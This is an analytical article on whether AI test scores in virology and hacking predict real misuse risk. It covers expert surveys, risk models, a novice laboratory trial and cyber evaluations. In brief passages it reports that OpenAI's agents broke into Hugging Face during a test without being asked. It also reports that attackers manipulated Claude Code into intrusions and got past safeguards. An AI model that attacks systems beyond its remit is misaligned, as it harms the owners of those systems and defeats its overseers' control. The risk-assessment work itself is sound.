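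Some respondents may also not have heard about o3's virology result, and Parry and colleagues don't describe telling them about it before asking them to estimate the risk. Others may have known and decided that a written test mattered less than the earlier group had assumed. The later survey is therefore weak evidence against the 1.5% estimate, but it shows that publicly announcing the milestone didn't lead forecasters in general to adopt that estimate.

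### What results from a laboratory would do to the forecast

The later survey also tied the risk to something closer to an attack than a test score. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat in 2026 of Active Site's trial, in which novices attempt three core laboratory tasks with or without AI. Their median estimates rose with the share of the AI group that succeeded:

| Novices who succeed with AI in the imagined trial | Median risk of an outbreak |
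|---|---|
| 5% (no large uplift) | 0.3% |
| 25%, against 5% with the internet alone | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold uplift therefore roughly doubled the forecast risk. The risk rose almost linearly, by about 0.2 percentage points for every ten-point increase in success. Respondents evidently thought novices' lack of laboratory skill was one of several obstacles.

This makes the earlier 1.5% look high. Along the same line, a risk of 1.5% would correspond to a trial in which about 60% of novices succeeded, but only about 5% of the AI group succeeded in the 2025 trial. The experts in the first survey also attached the 1.5% to a score on a written test, which should be weaker evidence than success in a laboratory. One could still defend 1.5% by arguing that a model able to match top virologists would help experienced people too, or would soon be followed by much better models.

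Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their risk estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median risk estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Respondents lowered their forecasts of novices' ability to complete a full virus protocol by much more than they lowered their risk estimates, which again suggests that they saw other obstacles or other sources of danger.

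The whole group's fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is too small to be strong evidence. A footnote seems to give 0.2% as the first-round median for all 77 respondents, where the main text gives 0.3%, so the change may be no larger than the difference made by which respondents are included. The new median is also below the lowest point on the curve, although no hypothetical result was worse than the actual one. One person could hardly hold both views, but medians can conflict in this way, particularly if they come from different rounds.

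Estimates also converged in the second round. Parry and colleagues think seeing the trial's result and each other's forecasts led to greater consensus. Since respondents saw both, we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the result and how much from people moving towards the group.

### How Righetti converts a test result into a risk

Asking people for a conditional probability doesn't reveal their reasoning. Peppin and colleagues recommended analysing the whole risk chain, including materials, skills and facilities, rather than only testing what an AI model knows. Righetti's six-parameter model does this for one scenario, and he publishes the numbers, so readers can see which assumptions produce the answer.

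His scenario is an attack by at most five people, none of them directed by a state or terrorist organisation. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people. That threshold is lower than the 2025 survey's, but his scenario covers fewer causes because it leaves out accidents, larger groups and governments.

He then defines AI capabilities by the results of studies that someone could run. With an "AI Lab Coach", the share of science graduates who can complete an influenza protocol in three months would rise by ten percentage points. An "AI Ops Coach" would help them write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at seven out of nine on average, compared with 3.5 for teams with only the internet in an earlier study. His main scenario requires AI to reach both thresholds, before any new safeguards.

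Next he estimates each parameter for three groups of people. The table gives his central values, with an arrow where the scenario changes them. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

| | People with doctorates in laboratory biology | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
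| Would also overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.60% → 1.21% | 0.16% → 3.43% | 0.05% → 1.04% |

Some of Righetti's tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped. His calculation uses it as the share who get through, and only that reading gives numbers close to his results.

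The yearly chance of an attack by anyone is about 0.8% today and 5.7% in the scenario. Righetti assumes that one attack in five becomes an epidemic, so the central values give a yearly risk of an epidemic of about 0.16% today and 1.1% in the scenario. He also ran 100,000 simulations, each with different values drawn from his ranges, and got a median of 0.15% today and 1.05% in the scenario.

Finally, he estimates the harm by assuming that an epidemic of this kind kills about 2.5 million people, a figure based mainly on the history of natural epidemics. His median estimate of expected deaths then rises from 2,000 a year to 14,000. At a standard American value of about $8.75 million per statistical life, the additional 12,000 deaths come to roughly $100 billion a year, which meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

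In another scenario, AI also helps identify a more dangerous virus. The yearly risk is only slightly higher, at 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 because Righetti assumes a much deadlier epidemic. A forecasting question limited to whether deaths will exceed 100,000 would capture little of that difference.

### Which assumptions do the work

On these central values, people with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk today but only about a fifth in the scenario, where science graduates account for three-fifths. Most of the increase therefore comes from people who are currently very unlikely to succeed, which is why Righetti wants trials to measure how much AI helps them.

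A trial of science graduates would measure only one of the changes in the table. If their laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% and nothing else changes, the risk goes from 0.16% to about 0.47%, about a third of the full increase. The rest depends on Righetti's judgement that AI would also help the other two groups, and that graduates and everyone else would be twice as willing to try if they knew success was more likely. Without the assumed increase in willingness, the risk in the scenario would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

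The operational threshold doesn't change any number in the table. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning would raise the success rate, but that the extra people who could then make a virus would be less capable on average than those who can today. He treats the two effects as cancelling out. This is a reasonable first approximation, but someone who accepts the laboratory part of the scenario and rejects the planning part should expect a smaller rise.

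The number of people who would try is the parameter with the weakest evidence. Attempts are rare, some may never become public, and no experiment can measure the intention to kill thousands of people. Righetti uses two comparisons. Past plots involving unconventional weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates, and assassination attempts on American presidents suggest about 0.1. Some respondents to the 2025 survey gave answers as high as 100 per million, but he thinks they may have misunderstood the question. His own range for graduates is 0.003 to 0.3, a factor of 100.

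This is a large part of why Righetti's range for the scenario runs from 0.15% to almost 13%. The relative increase is less uncertain than the level of risk. If everyone were ten times as willing to attack, today's risk and the scenario's risk would both be about ten times higher, and the increase would still be sevenfold. Changing the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic would also leave the relative increase the same. Differences between groups do affect it, though. If only the graduates were ten times as willing as he assumes, the risk would rise more than sixteenfold.

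Better data could narrow the estimates for some of the other parameters. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters to estimate how many people in the world could cause a pandemic, excluding those who work for states in an official capacity. The question focuses on newly trained virologists and the resources of biotechnology startups, so the answers should be more useful for estimating today's risk than for estimating how many novices AI might add.

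### The 0.1% to 0.6% estimate

Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to review his model and give their own estimates. In their median estimate for the same scenario, the annual risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. The online abstract of Righetti's report presents those figures as his own conclusion, but the full report attributes them to the reviewers and gives his estimate as a rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The risk rises six- or sevenfold in both estimates, and the difference between them is small compared with the uncertainty.

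The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The reviewers read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they answered, so his numbers could have influenced theirs. This concern is somewhat reduced because he chose experts with differing published views and reviewers could depart from the model in their final estimates. But the superforecasters were drawn from those who gave high-quality answers in the 2025 survey, and Righetti used the survey's results to help set his parameters, so his sixfold or sevenfold rise isn't independent support for the survey's fivefold rise.

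The estimates agree better on the effect of a ten-percentage-point rise in laboratory success. In Righetti's model, such a rise among graduates adds about 0.3 percentage points to the yearly risk if nothing else changes. On the curve from Parry and colleagues, the same rise among novices adds about 0.2 points. The tasks and the definitions of an epidemic differ, so the similarity may be partly luck, but neither result suggests that such a rise alone would add a whole percentage point.

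### Starting from a test score

Neither method goes directly from a test score to a risk. A forecaster who has only a VCT result needs to estimate how likely it makes various levels of success in a laboratory, and then average the risks. Suppose that after a model matches the virologists, someone gives a 90% chance that about 5% of novices would succeed with its help, an 8% chance that 25% would, and a 2% chance that 50% would. With the later sample's median for each case, the risk is:

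0.90 × 0.3% + 0.08 × 0.7% + 0.02 × 1.3% ≈ 0.35%

No set of weights could bring this estimate to 1.5%, because the highest risk in the sum is 1.3%. The calculation leaves out some ways a capable model might add to the danger, such as helping people who already have expertise. In Righetti's scenario, doubling the laboratory success of people with doctorates adds about 0.12 percentage points. To defend a much larger rise, a forecaster would have to identify another route that accounts for it, or explain why good answers on the test should make success by novices much more likely than these weights imply.

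## Checking the tests against results in the laboratory

A forecaster who starts from a VCT score has to guess how often people would succeed in a laboratory with the model's help. This would be easier if the test had criterion validity, meaning that its scores predict the real-world outcome they stand for. Researchers have compared test scores with laboratory results only a few times, and only once on a large scale.

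Active Site's trial began in June 2025, two months after SecureBio reported that o3 outperformed 94% of specialists on virology troubleshooting questions. Participants could use o3 and the other leading models of the time. If outperforming virologists on these questions makes a model good at coaching people in the laboratory, the trial should have shown some sign of it.

### Eight weeks with and without a model

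*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, whose 153 participants had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

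Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers told participants what to produce, but participants had to find their own instructions and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could not ask a person for help. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the classifiers can't explain a poor result.

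There were five tasks, three of which made up the core sequence for producing a virus. The virus was a harmless one that can't replicate by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
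| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the result that Hong and colleagues chose in advance as their main one. It represents four people with models and five without. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, although the one for growing cells comes close.

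Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the difference for growing cells was larger (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. This is fairly weak evidence that models helped. Hong and colleagues made the comparison for several tasks, which raises the chance that one would look significant by luck, and excluding people who stopped attending can upset the balance that randomisation created.

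Other results also suggest that models helped modestly. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than people without them. Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. A larger share of the model group completed each step except the final step of assembling DNA. Models seem to have helped people get started and make more progress, but they don't seem to have helped more people finish.

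### What nine completions can show

Two more completions would have put the model group ahead. With numbers this small, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The main result is therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial by assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish. Since only 6.6% of the internet group finished, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a completion rate of about 12% with models. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

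The result is still more informative about large effects than small ones. Suppose we compare the hypothesis that models have no effect with various other hypotheses, and give each one whatever underlying completion rates fit the data best. "No effect" then explains the nine completions:

- about 2.6 times as well as a doubling of the completion rate;
- about 7 times as well as a tripling;
- about 18 times as well as a fourfold rise.

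Someone who thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely before the trial would still give the doubling a 28% chance afterwards. With the same starting odds, a fourfold rise would have about a 5% chance. So "the trial found no uplift" is too strong a summary, but it would be hard to defend a claim that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists.

The difference in percentage points matters too, because Righetti's risk model uses a ten-point rise in laboratory success. The trial's 95% interval for the difference, calculated by one common method, runs from about ten points lower with models to seven points higher. This narrowly excludes his threshold, though he defined it for a different virus, for science graduates and for three months of work.

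Hong and colleagues tried to get more out of the data by pooling all five tasks in one statistical model. Its central estimate is that language models multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that the true figure is above 1 is about 86%. (The upper limit happens to be the same as in the interval for the core sequence, but it comes from a different calculation.)

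The pooled estimate for the whole core sequence is a ratio of 1.32, even though fewer people with AI models than without them finished it. The estimate can be this high because the statistical model also uses results from the tasks where the AI group did better. That is reasonable if help with one task predicts help with another, but the transcripts give a reason to doubt that it does. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned beforehand.

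The nine completions came from people who succeeded at both assembling DNA and producing the virus. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the other, we would expect only about four such people in the whole trial. Some novices were evidently much more able or persistent than others, and when a handful of them decide the main result, it matters a lot which group they happened to join.

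### Where the advice went wrong

Low completion rates could mean that novices lacked the manual skill to carry out good advice, or that the advice was bad. The first figures on DNA assembly suggested that skill was the problem. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the trial recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 produced the DNA correctly, about 21% of those 56.

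Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, found that these figures were misleading. Many people who had requested the right pieces of DNA had also requested wrong ones, and their notebooks showed that they went on to use the wrong ones. Going by what each person used in their last attempt, the 77 divide as follows:

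- 17 never requested any materials;
- 27 used the wrong pieces of DNA;
- 4 used the right pieces but the wrong method;
- 17 had a workable plan and did not succeed in the laboratory;
- 12 succeeded.

Only 29 people therefore had a chance of success at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, twice the earlier figure. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit, since the people who chose wrongly might also have been clumsier. If everyone who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 32% of the model group would have completed the task. The figure for the internet group was 18%.

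People with models submitted their first requests sooner than people without, but they were no more likely to ask for the correct materials. One would expect a language model to be most useful for choosing the pieces, because a person can do that entirely on a screen. However, the transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

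This changes what the trial implies about the future, because a better model might correct wrong advice but won't fix clumsy hands. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written prompts better, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That is plausible, but correct advice in a retest is only the first condition for success, and 17 people failed even with a workable plan. SecureBio also has a stake in this, because it made the tests whose relevance the trial called into question.

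The VCT leaves out general molecular biology, which choosing pieces of DNA required, so models could outscore virologists on the test and still fail at this step. On SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers this subject, novices using models scored below experts, although they had beaten experts on the VCT. These low scores are consistent with the result on the one core task on which models brought no improvement. Two agreeing results are weak evidence, but they suggest that a score may predict laboratory success better when the test covers the same kind of work.

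### Larger gains on a screen

Zhang and colleagues, who compared novices with experts on those two tests, found much larger effects than Active Site did. Across all their computer-based biology tasks, they estimated that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Active Site's laboratory estimate for a typical task was 1.42, and the upper end of its interval was 2.62, so the two intervals don't quite overlap. The people, models and tasks were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this size.

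A multiplier can also make a small improvement sound large. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post about the study, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%. Novices with a model were still wrong about five times in six. The post also says that the task closest to misuse produced the noisiest results.

Zhang and colleagues also found that novices with models did worse than the same kind of models alone. Some novices may have misunderstood a good answer or decided against it. A benchmark score is therefore closer to an upper limit on the help a novice will receive than to an average.

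Research in medicine has led to a similar warning. University of Oxford (2026) describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people tried to identify health conditions and decide what to do about them. The researchers concluded that developers should test language models with real users before deploying them, much as drug companies run clinical trials. Patients differ from would-be virologists in many ways, but both have to describe problems they don't fully understand.

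Before Active Site's results appeared, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had run a pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The participants tried to make bacteria produce a human protein, either with an AI reasoning model or with the internet alone. Those with the model did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A significant result was unlikely with only ten people. If the groups had five people each, even four successes against one would not have been significant by the usual standard.

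Some AI developers have run trials with trained biologists instead of novices. In 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write plans for difficult virology work. Those with models scored 0.64 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a significant difference in a trial of 33 people. The assessors judged none of the plans fully viable. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with the model did about twice as well as those without it.

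These trials show that models can help people who already know the subject, but the participants wrote plans and did not carry them out. Anthropic also designed the trials and reported the results. Assessors' marks are probably a better guide to practical success than a multiple-choice score, since a plan has to be coherent from beginning to end. Nobody knows how much better, because no one has published a trial in which the same biologists wrote plans and then carried them out.

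### How much of the barrier is tacit

Sceptics find the gap between on-screen tests and laboratory results unsurprising. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a virus "is not as simple as introducing a DNA or RNA molecule into cells". Scientists learn through practice how to tell why a delicate experiment failed and what to change. The trial addressed some of Peppin and colleagues' complaints about weak methods, and it found a much smaller effect than the benchmarks had suggested.

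Participants' opinions partly support the sceptics. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, more easily by watching someone than by reading a model's reply. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

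The success rates fit the sceptics' account less well. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends heavily on careful handling and a trained eye, but more than half of the internet group managed it, and models seemed to help most with this task. More than four-fifths of both groups failed at DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty lies in making the right choices on a computer.

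Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" covers too many things. They use a standard division into three types: weak, which is judgement that experts could put into words but usually don't; somatic, which is bodily skill; and communal, which belongs to a group whose members each know a part. A language model could plausibly supply much of the first type, but it is much less clear how it would supply the second.

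Jia and colleagues also rank laboratory skills by difficulty. A beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a procedure and recognise common failures in weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that no document describes takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier but think the basic skills are not, citing the 131,500 biology degrees American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems, each year.

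Those numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of these students had teachers, classmates and working equipment, so the numbers are weaker evidence about someone who learns alone and in secret. The trial is more relevant here, and it gives each side some support. Of the 76 novices who worked without AI or a teacher, five completed the whole core sequence in eight weeks, so the barrier isn't absolute, but most did not finish.

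This argument is in some tension with the case for the VCT, which concentrates on difficult problems that call for experienced guidance. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, and that some expert judgement may be unnecessary for a dangerous outcome. If they are right, a model's ability to teach the basics matters more for that route than its skill at rare troubleshooting problems. The VCT tests the right thing if expert judgement is essential, as the sceptics hold, but it would still be unclear whether a model can pass that judgement on to a novice.

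The trial does not measure the separate obstacle of obtaining equipment and materials, because the organisers provided a working laboratory and everything the participants needed. They also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Hong and colleagues caution that their results don't show that anyone could set up a laboratory or complete such a project independently. Someone who did so would still have to turn the result into an attack. According to Transformer, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a nerve agent in 1995 but handled its release so badly that far fewer people died than could have.

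### Better models, better users and experts

The most obvious objection to the trial is that its models are out of date. By autumn 2026, no one appeared to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the evidence that newer models would help novices more is indirect. The best VCT scores had risen well above o3's. Hindustan Times reports that, in December 2025, two RAND scientists showed that commercial models could help with the hardest stage of assembling a virus's genetic material. The same month, AISI reported that leading models could reliably write laboratory procedures for making viruses and bacteria. These results are evidence that models give better advice, which was one of the things missing in 2025, but they don't show how many novices would succeed.

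Another reply is that the participants did not know how to use the models. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show a problem. Righetti, who worked on the trial and has made his own estimates of risk, writes in a post for METR (2026) that such studies measure a model's ability and its users' skill together. They may therefore underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools built around the model.

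The data don't clearly support this explanation. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, nor were those who uploaded more images. But people may turn to a model more often when an experiment is going badly, which would hide any benefit. A future trial could settle this by giving a randomly chosen group of participants much more training.

The conditions also differed from those of a real attempt. Participants could work only during the sessions and could not study at home, whereas a determined person could take as long as they liked. But participants did not have to hide their work, buy anything or pay for failed experiments. It is therefore hard to say whether someone acting in secret would do better or worse.

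The most important reply for risk may be that models will help experts before novices, because experts ask better questions and can recognise wrong answers. In a 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using a model raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant. Experts in Anthropic's trials, which used newer models, gained more. If this pattern holds in the laboratory, trials with novices will show a benefit only after models have begun to help experts.

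Righetti agrees that trials with experts are needed, but expects them to be much harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define when they are attempting something new. Work closer to real weapons would also need stricter oversight. No one seems to have published a laboratory trial of whether models help trained biologists, so the claim that experts benefit most is based on written work.

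### How much the virology milestone has predicted

The evidence that a high VCT score predicts laboratory success is weak. Seventy-seven novices had access for eight weeks to a model that had passed the virology milestone, but this made no measurable difference to how many of them completed the core tasks. The models of that summer did not enable novices to do a virologist's work, though they may have helped modestly.

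To learn how laboratory success changes as VCT scores rise, researchers would need to compare models with clearly different scores, each used by a similar group of people on the same tasks. Active Site's trial instead compared people who had access to models with people who didn't, and those with access could switch freely between models from three developers. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence on whether a model that scores 55% helps people in the laboratory more than one that scores 35%.

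A later trial with better results would not show whether troubleshooting scores predict laboratory performance better than other scores do. Scores on most biology benchmarks have risen together, so if novices do much better in 2027, the VCT and nearly every other test will appear to have predicted it. To tell the tests apart, a trial would have to include models released at about the same time that do well on different tests.

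Such a trial is expensive, but not prohibitively so. According to Righetti, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to build the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He proposes running a trial about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean. He adds that testing another model is simple once participants have been recruited, because most of the costs are fixed. But each additional model needs its own group of participants, and at completion rates near 6% those groups would have to be very large. The groups could be smaller if the trial judged models mainly on individual tasks and intermediate steps, where about half the participants succeed. Success on these is less direct evidence, however, that anyone could complete the whole sequence.

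Until someone runs a trial like that, the asymmetry Ho and Berg described still applies, and a forecaster can learn more from a low VCT score than from a high one. The virology question in the 2025 survey measured something a capable coach would probably need, but respondents had to judge for themselves how it related to biological risk.

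## Checking the approach against cyber misuse

Human-caused epidemics are too rare to check virology scores against, but cybersecurity allows a rough check of the same reasoning. AISI has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023, attackers already use the models, and developers publish reports about the attackers they catch. If test scores give good warning of harm, the link between scores and harm should appear first in cybersecurity.

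AI skill is also easier to measure in cyber than in biology. Jasper Götting, SecureBio's head of AI research, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that a jump in cyber capabilities is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments".

### How fast the scores rose

AISI gives models hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, tasks become about 2.8 times as long at the slower rate and 5.9 times as long at the faster rate. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI doesn't know whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

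These figures use the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which makes scores comparable over time but understates what the models can do. It timed human experts on only about a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Leaving out any single model changes the 4.7-month figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend doesn't depend on one result. But only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the test is close to saturation.

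AISI's harder test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first completion of the test, in April 2026. Results for a newer version of Mythos Preview followed in May.

| Model | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
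| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to establish from the table that the newer Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5, because three successes in ten are compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported GPT-5.5's result as two in ten, before AISI published the figure of three. A milestone defined as the first completion also depends on luck, since a model with only a 5% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time.

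Opus 4.6 got through 16 steps on average, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. The average number of steps rose much more smoothly than the number of completions, so a forecaster who watched only for completions would have missed most of the progress.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the models began with access to it. The test also didn't penalize them for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but can't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

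Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, partly to give defenders a head start. That lead was short. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that GPT-5.5, which AISI found comparable, is generally available.

### What attackers were doing

In early 2025, the most novel misuse Anthropic had detected was an influence operation that used Claude to decide when fake social media accounts should comment on or share other people's posts. Anthropic had also seen people use Claude to try stolen passwords on other accounts and to commit recruitment fraud.

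In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more serious case in which a state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming tool, into trying to break into targets around the world. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the model exploited vulnerabilities, stole credentials and made tactical decisions, and needed people only at a few key moments.

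Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack instead of only answering questions. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and took over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Criminals suspected of working with the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Microsoft had already reported on one of the first group's methods, so at least part of this account doesn't depend on Anthropic alone.

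Anthropic has also compared 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which can show a trend that individual cases can't. It rated 33% of the attackers in the first six months as medium risk or higher, and 56% in the second six months. Two-thirds of all the attackers used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, while only 54 used it to move deeper into a network after breaking in. Over the year, attackers used AI less for phishing and more for work inside systems they had already entered.

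The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who could not do it themselves. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many techniques the same people would have used without AI.

### Whether misuse followed the scores

Both scores and misuse rose, but the delay between them depends on the milestone. AISI says no model could complete an expert-level hacking task before April 2025. Anthropic reported the espionage campaign seven months after that date. No model completed the 32-step simulation until five months after Anthropic's report, so a forecaster using it as an early warning would have received the warning after the attack.

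This happened because the attackers chose the targets, supplied the surrounding software and stepped in when necessary, so they didn't need a model that could do everything. Skilled people may therefore start using AI for harm well before it reaches the threshold on a test of what it can do alone.

The espionage campaign also poses a problem for counting incidents. It involved 30 techniques, similar to many medium-risk attackers, but Anthropic gave it the maximum risk score of 100 because the model worked so independently.

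The rise from 33% to 56% is too large to be chance if the 832 accounts divide fairly evenly between the two periods. The way the accounts were selected is a bigger problem. Anthropic says it picked them from a larger number of banned accounts because it had enough detail about what the attackers did. Attackers who give a model long, complicated jobs probably leave more detail, so a change in how people use Claude, or in how well Anthropic detects misuse, could raise the share even if the attackers were no more dangerous. The figure also doesn't show whether the number of attacks or victims increased.

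Developers' reports have other gaps. Anthropic can't see what people do with rival models or with open-weight models on their own computers. It chose the cases in its September 2026 report because they were notable, not because they were typical. It also has mixed incentives, since an alarming report can support its case for stronger controls but shows that criminals got past its safeguards.

Attackers in that report's cyber cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Mythos or Fable, its most capable ones. Anthropic attributes this to its safeguards on the stronger models. Restricted access must also have helped, though some misuse may have escaped detection. Whatever the reason, the highest score achieved by any model is a poor guide to the capabilities most attackers have access to. A more relevant measure would be the best score among widely available models, including open-weight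 models, which trail closed ones by some months.

Statistics on ransomware, exploited vulnerabilities or financial losses would measure harm more directly, but they usually combine attacks that involved AI with attacks that didn't. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars. If the total were $500 billion a year and AI added $5 billion, it would rise by only 1%, too little to distinguish from ordinary changes and errors in the data.

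Defenders' use of AI makes the totals even harder to interpret. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. If they find and fix more weaknesses, published counts of vulnerabilities will rise while systems become safer. Successful attacks could also fall while AI greatly helps attackers, if it helps defenders more. Flat totals would therefore not show that the capability scores were a false alarm.

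The 2026 incidents in which AI agents reached real systems without being asked belong in a separate count from misuse. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. This is strong evidence that AI can attack a real company, and therefore that the scores reflect a practical skill, but no criminal or government chose the target. Counting it as misuse would make human attackers look more active than they were.

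A forecast can easily conflate the two. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that he anticipates a "Mythos moment" for biology, and potentially either another disruption on the scale of the Hugging Face attack or a real bioweapon incident within a year. A jump in test scores, an AI agent's intrusion and a biological attack would each need its own forecasting question.

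### Turning cyber scores into expected losses

SaferAI has tried to link AI models' scores on cyber benchmarks to harm through expert estimates. It started with a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which covered one step in an attack on a large company. Cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy malware successfully, assuming it had already completed the earlier steps.

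The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI. The researchers showed them five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, in order of difficulty. The fastest human teams took seven minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its AI could solve. They put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

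The second range is wide because the experts disagreed. Some thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so an AI that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Others thought that puzzles are tidy and isolated, while real malware has to deal with many connected problems at once. Biologists disagree in the same way about how well troubleshooting questions reflect laboratory work. Testing AI on more puzzles would not settle the disagreement about cyber misuse, and the researchers recommend trials that measure how much AI helps people do the real task.

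The panel was also very small. Seven of the 20 invited experts answered throughout, and the researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood the question. Some participants said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had pushed them to raise their estimate each time.

In December 2025, SaferAI published models of nine complete attack scenarios. Each estimates a yearly loss:

expected loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

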